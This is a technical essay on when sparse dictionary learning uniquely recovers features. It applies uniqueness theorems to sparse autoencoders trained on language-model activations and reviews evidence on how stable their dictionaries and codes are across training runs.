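Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sufficiently varied data determine a dictionary D with m atoms. They constructed a list of k·C(m, k)² codes that does not depend on D. It has k·C(m, k) codes on every support of size k, and any k codes on the same support are linearly independent. If D has spark above 2k, and a rival dictionary with m atoms also gives each activation that D produces from these codes a code with at most k atoms, then the rival has the same atoms as D up to order and scale, and its codes match the original ones after the corresponding reordering and rescaling. The rival does not have to satisfy the spark condition.

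The data cannot determine the order or scale of the dictionary's atoms, because reordering the atoms along with their weights, or doubling an atom and halving its weights, produces the same data. Requiring atoms to have length one fixes their scale up to sign, and requiring non-negative codes fixes the sign too.

The proof has two steps:

1. Consider the k·C(m, k) activations on one support of D. The rival has only C(m, k) supports, so at least k of these activations share one. They are independent, so the k rival atoms on that support span the same space as the k original atoms.
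2. This holds for every support of D. Intersecting the spaces gives matching spaces for sets of k − 1 atoms, then k − 2, and finally for single atoms, as with the two planes above.

The theorem therefore requires every support to occur, but the values on each support only have to be generic. Hillar and Sommer also prove versions with random values, which need only k + 1 samples per support. In one version, D is fixed first, and the random codes identify it with probability one. In another, the codes are drawn first and identify all dictionaries outside a set of measure zero. Neither version implies the original theorem, in which one list of codes works for every D with a large enough spark, just as a guarantee for a fixed vector does not imply a uniform one.

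Hillar and Sommer state that if the supports are random too, ((k + 1)/β)·C(m, k) samples are enough with probability 1 − β. Their derivation treats all ways of dividing the samples among the supports as equally likely, which is wrong for independent draws. With m = 16, k = 3 and β = 0.5, the formula gives 4,480 samples, or eight per support on average. About 24 of the 560 supports would then have fewer than the four samples that the proof needs. About 10,000 samples are enough for a 99% chance that every support has at least four.

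### Fewer supports

Garfinkle and Hillar showed that the data need not contain every support. A set of supports is enough if each atom belongs to the same number of them and is the only atom common to all the supports that contain it. If we arrange the m atoms in a circle, the m runs of k neighbours meet this condition. If m = k², we can instead arrange the atoms in a square and use its k rows and k columns as supports, so 128 supports are enough for 4,096 atoms with k = 64.

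For m = 16 and k = 3, the results compare as follows.

| Result | What the codes identify | Supports needed | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, constructed codes | every D with spark above 2k | 560 | 940,800 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random values | one D fixed beforehand, with probability one | 560 | 2,240 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, runs of neighbours | every D with spark above 2k | 16 | 17,936 |

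Garfinkle and Hillar reduce the number of samples mostly by using fewer supports. Each support still needs (k − 1)·C(m, k) + 1 samples, because the first step of the proof has to allow for every support that could occur in a competing decomposition. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, that is about 10⁹⁸ samples per support. These counts are sufficient, but nobody has shown they are necessary. In simulations with few supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of the stated number was usually enough for the first step to work.

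The theorem also covers approximate reconstruction. If a rival dictionary reproduces every activation to within a small enough error ε, each of its atoms lies within C₁ε of a true one, after reordering and rescaling. The constant C₁ depends on the dictionary and the codes, and there is no efficient general way to compute it.

A rival dictionary with too many atoms can still contain some of the true ones. With runs of three neighbours among 16 atoms, each surplus atom lowers the guaranteed number of recovered atoms by two, so a rival with 20 atoms must contain at least eight true ones. The rival's size must be limited because a dictionary with one atom per activation fits any data.

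### Applying the theorem to TopK autoencoders

*Position* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2025) uses Hillar and Sommer's theorem to argue that TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should learn the same features in every training run. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, whereas a standard SAE encourages sparsity with an ℓ1 penalty.

They tested this with a Gaussian dictionary of 16 atoms in eight dimensions and 50,000 samples, each combining three random atoms with Gaussian weights. A learned dictionary's score was the highest average absolute cosine similarity over all one-to-one matchings of its atoms with the true atoms. The TopK SAE scored 0.97 and the standard SAE 0.63. The standard SAE's score is close to chance, because with only eight dimensions, two unrelated random dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.6.

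The theorem that Song and colleagues quote requires 940,800 samples, almost 19 times as many as they used. But the version with random values needs only four samples per support, and their data contain about 89 on average. The spark of a Gaussian dictionary in eight dimensions is 9, which exceeds 2k = 6. So the true dictionary is almost surely the only one with 16 atoms that reproduces all the samples exactly with three atoms each. The data were sufficient, so the missing 0.03 must come from the SAE or its training.

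Song and colleagues restate the theorem with the spark condition on both dictionaries, although the original requires it for only one. They derive the condition from a round-trip property, which says that decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result returns the same code. This property implies a spark above 2k, since an encoder cannot return two different codes for one activation, but it has to hold for every k-sparse code, not just those seen in training. To connect it with training, they assume zero reconstruction error and a training set in which every k-sparse code occurs as an encoder output. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the second assumption on finite data, but it is actually false for every finite dataset, because there are infinitely many k-sparse codes.

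A TopK encoder cannot recover every k-sparse code from the vector it decodes to when the dictionary is overcomplete and k ≥ 2. The encoder computes Wx + b and returns the largest entries unchanged. To return the correct weights for all codes on a support, the row of WD for each atom in the support must have a 1 at that atom and a 0 at the others. Any two atoms share some support, so WD would have to be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m, but WD has rank at most d < m. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves a similar result: encoders with one linear layer followed by a nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code when m > d, although they may recover most.

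The same argument rules out zero error on the synthetic data. If a TopK SAE without a decoder constant reproduced all 50,000 samples exactly, then by the random-value theorem its atoms and codes would be the true ones, up to order and scale. Each support has at least four samples, enough to force WD to be the identity again. This encoder therefore cannot exactly fit data varied enough to identify the dictionary.

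Almost every dictionary with d ≥ 2k satisfies the spark condition, so that condition was not the main difficulty. Explaining the score of 0.97 requires a theorem about approximate reconstruction. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem is the natural candidate, but it requires 1,121 samples on each support it uses, far more than 89.

The choice of encoder can also affect which dictionary the SAE learns. In simulations, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with an iterative ℓ1 solver. This still performed worse than using a dictionary learned with that solver from the start.

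Song and colleagues also trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data generated from 80 features. The SAEs matched the true atoms with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77, since each run could use its surplus atoms differently. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms reached an agreement of about 0.80 between runs. Chance agreement is below 0.2 in that model's 768 dimensions, so the runs found much of the same structure. Agreement averaged 0.96 for the most frequent group of features and 0.51 for the rarest.

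### Rivals of other sizes

Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model, or how many are active at once. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, therefore compare D with dictionaries of other sizes and sparsity levels. They assume non-negative codes and the lower half of the RIP at level 2k, meaning that there is a γ > 0 such that ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2k-sparse v. This condition implies a spark above 2k and limits the effect of errors. Any other dictionary, with k′ active atoms, has to satisfy the same condition at level 2k′.

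They also assume that the codes are K-rich, where K is their name for k. On every support of size k, the codes that occur must not fit into finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. For k ≥ 2, this requires infinitely many different codes on every such support.

Under these assumptions, their Theorem 1 covers rivals with m′ atoms, at most k′ of them active, that reproduce every activation exactly:

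- If m′ = m and k′ = k, the rival is D with its atoms reordered.
- No rival has k′ < k, whatever its size.
- If m′ < m, then k′ ≥ 2k.

The factor of two can be exact. For example, suppose each activation is a positive multiple of e1, e2 or (e1 + e2)/√2, so a dictionary of these three vectors gives k = 1. The smaller dictionary of e1 and e2 also represents every activation, but it needs two atoms for the diagonal direction.

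To prove the last claim, Peng and colleagues link each atom of D to the rival atoms needed to write it. If k′ < 2k, small groups of atoms in D are linked to enough rival atoms, but not too many. They prove that every atom of D can then be matched with a different rival atom, so the rival dictionary has at least as many atoms as D.

The theorem does not exclude every rival close to D. For example, a rival can replace an atom a2 with a rescaled copy of a2 − λa1 for some small λ > 0. Any code that used a2 can use a1 and the new atom instead, with non-negative weights. The rival has the same number of atoms and needs at most k + 1 of them per activation. If D satisfies the lower RIP with some margin, so does the rival. An SAE that allows one more active atom than necessary can therefore fit the data exactly with a slightly different dictionary. The theorem also does not exclude rivals with more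 than m atoms and the same k.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, for almost every D with m > d, a smaller competing dictionary with m′ > d atoms needs k′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(m − m′)/m. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer atoms would need at least 309 active atoms, however small k is. When the competing dictionary has only one atom fewer, this bound is nearly trivial, and the factor of two is the stronger result.

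Richness is a demanding assumption. With 131,072 features and 128 active at once, there are about 10⁴³⁹ possible supports. Even if the data included every possible text, some supports would never occur, because no word starts with both "a" and "b".

### What persistence is evidence for

Peng and colleagues' second theorem requires much less variety. For any two features, the first must occur without the second with probability bounded away from zero. The number of active features must be fixed, and their weights must have a density bounded above and below on each support. The theorem applies to dictionaries with m′ atoms, fewer than the number of features, that have the correct sparsity and an expected squared error within a constant factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary approximately recovers each feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all features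 beyond the m′ most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore also recover the common features that smaller ones recover.

To test this, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on about 90 million outputs from each of two text embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from Nvidia's Nemotron family. They called an atom persistent if, in every larger SAE, one-to-one matching paired it with an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of atoms persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Comparing atoms by when and how strongly they fired, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

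In thousands of dimensions, chance cannot explain these figures, and they are strong evidence against the view that larger SAEs replace all broad features with narrower ones. They are weaker evidence that the dictionary is unique. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the matches for one atom in two larger SAEs could be at right angles to each other.

Repeated runs can also produce the same result because of the method. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, normally returns the same directions each time we run it on the same data, even though any rotation of those directions within the space they span describes the data equally well. Similarly, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could converge on the same one of many equally good dictionaries because they share a training objective.

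Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched across collections, compared with at most 15% for PCA. The overlap is therefore not just a product of one dataset, but it could still depend on the encoder and objective, which were of the same kind in all the SAEs.

The theorem does not predict a figure near 70% either. If feature frequencies fall with the square of their rank, it guarantees the recovery of √4,096 = 64 atoms, up to an unknown constant, whereas almost 3,000 persisted. In simulations with known features, SAEs also recovered many more of them than the theorem guarantees.

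### Features that imply other features

Many features are neither independent nor always together. A text about jazz is also about music, while a text about music need not mention jazz. Let a1 be the atom for music and a2 the atom for jazz. For any λ ≥ 0,

z1·a1 + z2·a2 = (z1 + λz2)·a1 + z2·(a2 − λa1).

Since feature 1 is active whenever feature 2 is, the right-hand side uses no extra atoms, and its weights are non-negative. The data therefore cannot determine the direction of the jazz atom or the strength of the music feature, but both versions agree on which texts activate each feature. Peng and colleagues' third theorem guarantees approximate recovery of this on-off pattern for families of one parent and two children, under similar assumptions about the data. An analyst could then trust that a text activates the music feature without trusting the feature's exact weight.

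Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, exclude such pairs by assumption. They require that, among the activations containing any given feature, the share that also contain any other particular feature is far below 1/√m, which is about 1.6% for m = 4,096 features. Even if all supports of 40 atoms were equally likely, the share would be 0.95%, which is not far below this limit. They also assume a bounded number of active features per activation, typical weights that are not too small, and nearly orthogonal atoms.

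In return, their uniqueness theorem does not require every support to occur, and the number of samples can be as low as the number of features. Because atoms rarely occur together, the matrix of codes can be approximately inverted, so a linear transformation of the data approximately recovers the atoms. But the conclusion is weaker than Hillar and Sommer's. It excludes only alternative decompositions that satisfy the same assumptions, so one whose atoms are often active together could still fit the data. It also allows an alternative decomposition to split one atom into several.

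Their experiments suggest that low co-occurrence also matters for training. With 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active at a time, their SAE algorithm recovered far fewer features once co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. Features learned from real text often co-occur more than this. In the largest Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one feature behaves like the parent of another, some of which form a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

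## Language-model activations under a learned dictionary

All the earlier examples with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 40-atom codes take their sizes from an experiment in which Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained each SAE on 512 million tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. A random dictionary of the same shape would have a spark of 769, so an activation with a 40-atom code would have no other code that sparse. We need to know how far this guarantee still holds when the dictionary is learned and the reconstruction is only approximate.

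### A dictionary that leaves every code ambiguous

Even if every training run found the same dictionary, the codes could still differ. By Theorem 3.2 of the paper, there is a dictionary D such that, for any continuous encoder with k-sparse codes, another continuous encoder gives codes that are just as sparse and meet the same limit on the reconstruction error, but use different atoms for some activation.

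For k = 40, the construction starts with the coordinate vectors e1 to e40. Two more atoms point along e39 + κe40 and κe39 + e40, for some κ between 0 and 1. The other 4,054 atoms can point anywhere in the span of e1 to e40. Every reconstruction then lies in this span, so we can write it with e1 to e40, or with e1 to e38 and the two added atoms. If the reconstruction has a nonzero component in the plane of e39 and e40, these two codes use different atoms, so at least one of them differs from the encoder's code.

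The result is strong because the same dictionary works against every encoder and every set of activations. But the theorem only establishes that such a dictionary exists, and the one in the proof ignores 728 of the 768 dimensions, so an SAE that reconstructs Pythia's activations reasonably well is unlikely to resemble it. The second encoder also needs negative weights, for example to write e39 with the slanted atoms, so the proof does not cover SAEs that allow only positive weights.

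### The restricted isometry property on observed supports

Checking the full RIP for 4,096 atoms and k = 40 is infeasible because it concerns every set of 80 atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition. For two independently drawn activations, S is the union of the supports of their codes. The dictionary has the approximate RIP with constant δ if, for almost every such pair, the RIP inequalities hold for every vector supported on S. This condition is uniform over the values on each union, but it covers only the unions that the encoder produces from the data.

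Their Theorem 3.6 uses it to compare two SAEs trained separately on the same distribution. If both have the approximate RIP with δ < 1 and a small enough reconstruction error, their dictionaries nearly agree up to the order and signs of the atoms, and so do their codes. As the error goes to zero, the differences do too. The theorem needs two further assumptions about the codes:

- Richness: for every atom, two observed supports have that atom and no other in common. For every pair of atoms, two disjoint observed supports contain one each.
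- Diversity: on every observed support, the weights have a density bounded away from zero on some set of positive volume.

The proof follows the plan of Hillar and Sommer's theorem but replaces exact equalities with small angles. Formalising it in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, revealed a mistake in the original diversity assumption. The proof needs k varied activations that share a support in the first SAE and also share one in the second, but the original assumption guaranteed only a shared support in the first; the density condition above fixes this. Lean has checked the matching argument and the explicit bounds, but the step from the density condition to the k activations is proved only on paper.

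### Rivals that remain

If an activation x equals Dz exactly and z has an observed support, the approximate RIP implies that no other code for x has an observed support. The difference between two such codes would be a non-zero vector on a covered union that D maps to zero, which the approximate RIP rules out. It does not rule out codes on supports that never occur in the training data, which contain at most 512 million of the roughly 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports.

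Garfinkle and Hillar's circle of six atoms from the previous section illustrates the problem, with the sixth atom scaled to a = (e1 + e3 + e5)/√3. The only minimal dependent set is {e1, e3, e5, a}, and no two pairs of neighbouring atoms together contain all four. The approximate RIP therefore holds, with δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Richness also holds, and we can choose weights that satisfy diversity. But √3a − e1 = e3 + e5, so the same vector has two different two-atom codes. Two SAEs that learned this dictionary could agree perfectly on the code with a and e1, even though the other code exists on e3 and e5, a pair that never occurs.

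Uniqueness and agreement between training runs are therefore separate properties, even where the theorem applies in full. Dismissing the rival because e3 and e5 never occur together would be circular, since we know only that the encoder never returned that pair, and we wanted to check the encoder's choices.

### An average cannot find the worst union

To measure how well a dictionary meets the condition, Nelson and colleagues compute a penalty for a set S of atoms,

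R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ(λ_i − 1)²,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S. This equals the sum of the squared inner products between different atoms in S, divided by |S|. The constant δ depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1, whereas R averages over all of them.

The R values measured on Pythia, between 0.114 and 0.183, are not enough to determine whether the atoms are linearly dependent or well conditioned. If 80 atoms are linearly dependent, with one eigenvalue equal to 0 and the other 79 equal to 80/79, R is 1/79, or about 0.013. The Pythia values are at least nine times as high, so they are compatible with exact dependence. They are also compatible with good conditioning, since 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions have an R of about 0.103 and eigenvalues that typically run from about 0.46 to 1.75.

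The reported figure also averages over inputs. For each input, it uses the 80 atoms with the largest encoder outputs instead of the union of two supports. Nelson and colleagues expect the 40 atoms ranked just below the chosen 40 to be the most entangled with them, so these sets are a sensible place to check for problems. The figure is still an average over the sets examined, whereas the definition concerns almost every union.

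A test that needs less computation can at least rule out a small δ. For any two atoms the SAE uses, some pair of activations has one atom in each support, so both atoms belong to a covered union. δ is therefore at least as large as the coherence of all the atoms in use. One pair with inner product 0.97 forces δ ≥ 0.97, but adds only about 0.024 to the penalty of an 80-atom set that contains both. A single near-parallel pair is thus enough to make the constant almost useless, whereas a few such pairs did little harm in the earlier analysis of uniformly drawn supports.

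### Near-perfect agreement on synthetic data, much less on Pythia

Nelson and colleagues compared four SAEs. The standard TopK SAE allows only positive weights. AbsTopK keeps the 40 outputs largest in absolute value, so weights can be negative. Their own model, iSAE, adds the penalty R to AbsTopK's training, and iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with five refining steps. They trained each SAE with several random seeds and matched the atoms of each pair of runs one to one.

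In the table, dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. Support overlap is the number of atoms that both codes use, divided by the number that at least one uses. For the last column, the authors discarded the encoders and ran orthogonal matching pursuit on each dictionary.

| Data | SAE | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap, encoders | Overlap, matching pursuit |
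|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

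The synthetic data come from 4,096 random atoms and exact 40-atom codes with random supports, random signs and continuous values. These data satisfy nearly every premise in this field by construction, and two runs of iSAE-ME on them agree almost completely. With true atoms drawn from clusters instead, iSAE-ME's overlap fell to 0.873. TopK is at a disadvantage on the original synthetic data because it needs two atoms for each direction that can have either sign.

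On Pythia, the overlap between encoders ranges from 0.375 to 0.631, or roughly 22 to 31 shared atoms out of 40. The multistep encoder has the lowest error of the four but also the lowest overlap, so better reconstruction did not bring more stable codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the low overlap is mostly due to optimisation. The activations may instead have no exact sparse structure for the runs to recover, and the results in the table are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

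The penalty lowered R from 0.183 to 0.114 and made matching pursuit more consistent, but the encoders became less consistent than under AbsTopK.

Matched codes seem to disagree mostly in their small weights. For AbsTopK, the difference between two matched codes has about 21% of a typical code's length, or 4.5% of its squared length. The roughly 18 atoms that only one of the two codes uses therefore have, on average, at most about a third of the typical weight. Judging only by agreement between runs, the largest weights are a safer basis for interpretation than all 40.

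### What the reported error does to the bounds

If two codes both reconstruct x within ε, the RIP bound from the section on Gaussian dictionaries limits the distance between them to 2ε/√(1 − δ). We can estimate ε from the error that Nelson and colleagues report. They scale activations and atoms to length one and give ‖x − x̂‖² as 0.166 for the TopK SAE, where x̂ is the reconstruction. This must be a sum over the 768 coordinates, because an average of 0.166 would mean a total squared error of 127, far too large for a trained SAE when x has length one. The TopK SAE therefore misses about 17% of the squared length, and the typical error is √0.166, or about 0.41.

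Two codes with this error can differ by up to 0.81/√(1 − δ). With a smallest eigenvalue of 0.46, as for typical random atoms, this bound is 1.2, which is more than the length of the reconstruction (about 0.91, ignoring the constant b′ that the decoder adds). The bound does not exclude even two codes that have no atom in common. Excluding those would require δ below about 0.43.

Theorem 3.6 fares worse. Its formal version requires an (unsquared) error of at most

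ζ(1 − δ)α/(8√k(α + 2)),

where α is at most 1 and shrinks as δ grows, and ζ measures how varied the codes on each support are. Even with δ = 0 and the largest ζ that unit-length activations permit, this comes to about 0.007 for k = 40. The actual error is some sixty times larger. The proof's own value of ζ has to allow for every support that the second SAE might use, and with that value the permitted error is below 10^−3,900. So the theorem shows that exact reconstruction would bring stability in the limit, under its assumptions, but it does not explain the overlaps measured on Pythia.

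### One token, premise by premise

Let x be a single token's activation, scaled to length one, and let z be its 40-atom code from the TopK SAE. We can now compare the premises of each kind of guarantee in the earlier sections with measurements.

This sparse code is not exact, since it misses 17% of the squared length. The table gives some evidence that a better encoder would not find an exact code either. The multistep encoder cut the error from 0.318 to 0.001 on data that had exact 40-atom codes, but only from 0.179 to 0.148 on Pythia activations.

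The size of the error matters because single atoms contribute so little. If the active atoms are nearly orthogonal, a typical weight is about 0.14. With weights refitted by least squares, dropping an atom of weight w adds about w² to the squared error. Dropping a typical atom raises the squared error from 0.166 to 0.187, and the error from 0.41 to 0.43. An analyst who would accept an error of 0.43 must therefore accept codes missing almost any single typical feature. Replacing the encoder's 40th-ranked atom with the 41st, the highest-ranked atom it left out, gives another natural rival code and will often change the fit very little.

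Fixed-vector theorems and the thresholds for Gaussian dictionaries assume a random dictionary. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares 40 published dictionaries with random ones of the same shape. It calculates how much interference from other atoms remains in the best linear read-out of each atom, then divides the average by the lowest value possible for any dictionary of that shape. This ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 for random dictionaries and between 1.0055 and 1.2018 for the published ones. It was 1.067 for a Pythia-160M dictionary with 4,096 atoms.

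An excess of 7% does not rule out duplicate atoms, because the score measures how unevenly the atoms fill the space. Borobia and colleagues point out that several copies of one orthonormal basis get a perfect score of 1, although no method can tell the copies apart.

The evidence for near-duplicates is less direct. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe how a feature that varies in more than one dimension could produce them. In their toy experiments, SAEs trained on points around a circle covered it with many atoms, each active on a short arc. They expect neighbouring atoms to have cosines close to 1 when an SAE uses many atoms for such a feature. They did not settle how often this happens in practice, and the effect disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the centre.

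If a dictionary contains such neighbours, swapping an atom of weight 0.14 for one at cosine 0.97 adds about 0.001 to the squared error after refitting, less than 1% of the error already present. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that closely aligned atoms are acceptable in a dictionary if they are never active for the same input. This restriction keeps each support well conditioned, but it does not make the code unique, because the swap replaces one aligned atom with the other and never uses both.

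Learned dictionaries can also contain nearly opposite atoms. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports such pairs among atoms active on a large share of tokens. An exactly opposite pair sums to zero, which rules out the strongest guarantee for non-negative codes, as the section on Gaussian dictionaries explained.

The next premise is that the dictionary and the code are independent. In a controlled comparison, Borobia and colleagues examined SAEs trained with the same recipe on the small model SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights. For the random copy, the scores were between 1.0038 and 1.0065, almost the level of a random dictionary, and the trained model's SAE scored higher at all ten layers. The departure from randomness therefore reflects what the model has learned, at least for this pair of models.

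We can also estimate how much the dictionary has adapted to the activations by comparing it with a random one. Suppose we fix x and draw 4,096 random atoms independently of it. Each set of 40 atoms then spans a random 40-dimensional subspace. Adding up the probabilities over all 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets shows that, with more than 99% probability, no 40-atom code has a squared error below 0.45. The trained dictionary reaches 0.166 with a simple encoder. Unless the constant b′ already accounts for most of the activation, this is only possible because D depends on activations like x, and the fixed-vector theorems exclude such dependence.

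Typical-support guarantees keep the dictionary fixed, which suits a trained SAE, but they require supports drawn uniformly, or at least independently of how the atoms are arranged. Peng and colleagues' parent and child features contradict uniform sampling. There is also reason to expect supports to depend on the atoms' arrangement, because of how the encoder works. The encoder computes one inner product per atom, and Nelson and colleagues start training with an encoder that approximately inverts the decoder. If two atoms remain nearly parallel and so do their encoder directions, their encoder outputs rise and fall together, and both atoms tend to be in the top 40.

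Training also links co-occurrence to geometry. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found in toy models with correlated features that atoms become mixtures of features when the permitted number of active atoms is too low or too high. The average absolute cosine between atoms was smallest at the true number. Nobody knows the true number for Pythia, and the experimenters chose 40. If 40 is wrong, training will blend the atoms of features that tend to occur together.

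Continuous values are the most plausible premise but the least helpful. Nelson and colleagues note that the TopK encoder is affine on the inputs with a given support. The weights it outputs therefore have a density if the activations for those inputs vary smoothly in at least 40 dimensions and the encoder does not reduce that variation to fewer than 40. They consider exceptions pathological. Strictly speaking, a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context has only finitely many activations, so no density exists, though a smooth distribution may be a good approximation. Features spread along a circle are a more serious exception, since two active atoms can then encode a single degree of freedom.

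Even perfectly continuous weights would rule out only rival decompositions that fit exactly. If a support contains 39 of the 40 active atoms, the distance from the reconstruction to the span of that support is at most the weight of the missing atom, typically 0.14, which is below the tolerance of about 0.41. Thickening the exceptional sets of measure zero by that tolerance leaves almost no codes outside all of them.

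### Different codes from the same dictionary

These estimates suggest that rival codes should be common, and experiments can test this by using a second method to find codes. An SAE encoder is a fast approximation to sparse coding (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, 2026) and may miss sparser or better-fitting codes in its own dictionary.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the trained encoder of an SAE with very sparse atoms to a one-shot version of orthogonal matching pursuit. On held-out data, the supports chosen by the two methods overlapped by about 82%. A high overlap is expected here because the methods select atoms in almost the same way, apart from a learned bias in the encoder. Matching pursuit also lowered the relative error by 0.024, which the paper attributes to refitting the weights. Many inputs therefore have a second code with as many atoms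 as the encoder's, and on average the second code fits slightly better.

The matching-pursuit column in the table of Pythia results compares matching pursuit on one run's dictionary with matching pursuit on another's, not with the encoder of the same SAE. The two AbsTopK dictionaries have a similarity of 0.873, but their matching-pursuit selections share only about 23 of 40 atoms. If every code had a clear margin over its alternatives, small changes to the atoms would not alter the selection so much. Nelson and colleagues similarly conclude that a stable dictionary need not be well-conditioned.

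The encoders agree more with each other than the two runs of matching pursuit do, but this does not make their codes closer to unique. Two encoders with the same architecture and objective can break ties in the same way, while matching pursuit greedily picks one atom at a time, so one close decision may change which atoms it picks afterward.

Finding the best code for x does not help if the features are not among the dictionary's atoms. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, the iterative ℓ1 solver mentioned in the previous section recovered synthetic codes almost perfectly with the true dictionary, even with 10,000 features. It did poorly with an SAE's dictionary because many atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

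### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Retraining changes the dictionary as well as the codes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the outputs of one layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner in the other run with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their atoms by this standard. With nine runs, about 35% of one run's atoms had no partner in any of the others.

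On the larger model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms, the share of atoms with a partner was 30%. Bigger dictionaries and more active atoms reduced this share, and longer training raised it. SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Atoms without a partner were often interpretable, so we cannot dismiss them all as noise.

This work shows that training produces many dictionaries for the same activations, each of which gives our token its own code. Nelson and colleagues cite it as evidence that one dictionary can give very different codes, but the experiment does not test that, because both the encoder and the dictionary changed from run to run.

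The size of the disagreement depends on how we match the atoms. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that researchers may compare directions, activation patterns, effects on the model's output or verbal explanations, and that one feature may correspond to several atoms in another dictionary. A one-to-one matching counts such a split as a mismatch. But in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a study of the image model CLIP, the ranking of architectures by consistency was the same whether atoms were matched by direction or by the images that activate them.

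*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that atoms that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable atoms matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface features of the text. Together, however, they describe low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear, with different axes in each run. The same ambiguity arises when two features always occur together, because the data then determine a plane but no particular pair of atoms in it.

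Dictionaries of different sizes can also give rival descriptions of the same activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that smaller SAEs miss information that larger ones capture. They also trained a second SAE on the atoms of a first one and found that many atoms were combinations of atoms that a smaller SAE had learned. A large SAE may thus describe a token with one specific atom where a smaller one uses several general ones. The longer description is a problem for the view that the atoms of the shorter one are the model's basic units, but it is not a counterexample to sparsest-code uniqueness, which concerns one dictionary and a fixed k.

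### Useful without being unique

Given their results, Paulo and Belrose treat an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, without claiming that it lists the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues likewise suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. On this view, an analyst needs a code that supports good predictions and interventions, and it doesn't matter if other codes do too.

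Two results support this position. Nelson and colleagues tested how well a few atoms from each SAE could identify known concepts in text. Accuracy was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four SAEs on Pythia, although their support overlaps ranged from 0.375 to 0.631. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* compared classifiers on eight text datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 94.6% with TopK codes, 95.8% with codes from a dictionary learned together with an ℓ1 solver, and 95.6% with the raw activations. Quite different descriptions of the same activations served about equally well, so success on such tasks cannot single out one of them.

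Nelson and colleagues take a stricter view, calling stability a "bare minimum" for research into a model's true mechanism and arguing that two SAEs that propose different mechanisms cannot both be correct. This is right if each list of atoms is meant to list the parts that the model uses, but too strong if the two lists are different axes for the same subspace. In that case both describe the same activations correctly, and a statement about the subspace holds in either.

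Uniqueness matters more for some claims than for others. An experiment can directly test whether adding an atom's direction makes the model more likely to refuse, even if other codes exist. But the claim that an activation contains no feature for deception depends on the chosen code, because another code with the same number of atoms and nearly the same error may include that feature. Experiments like the first don't remove this dependence.
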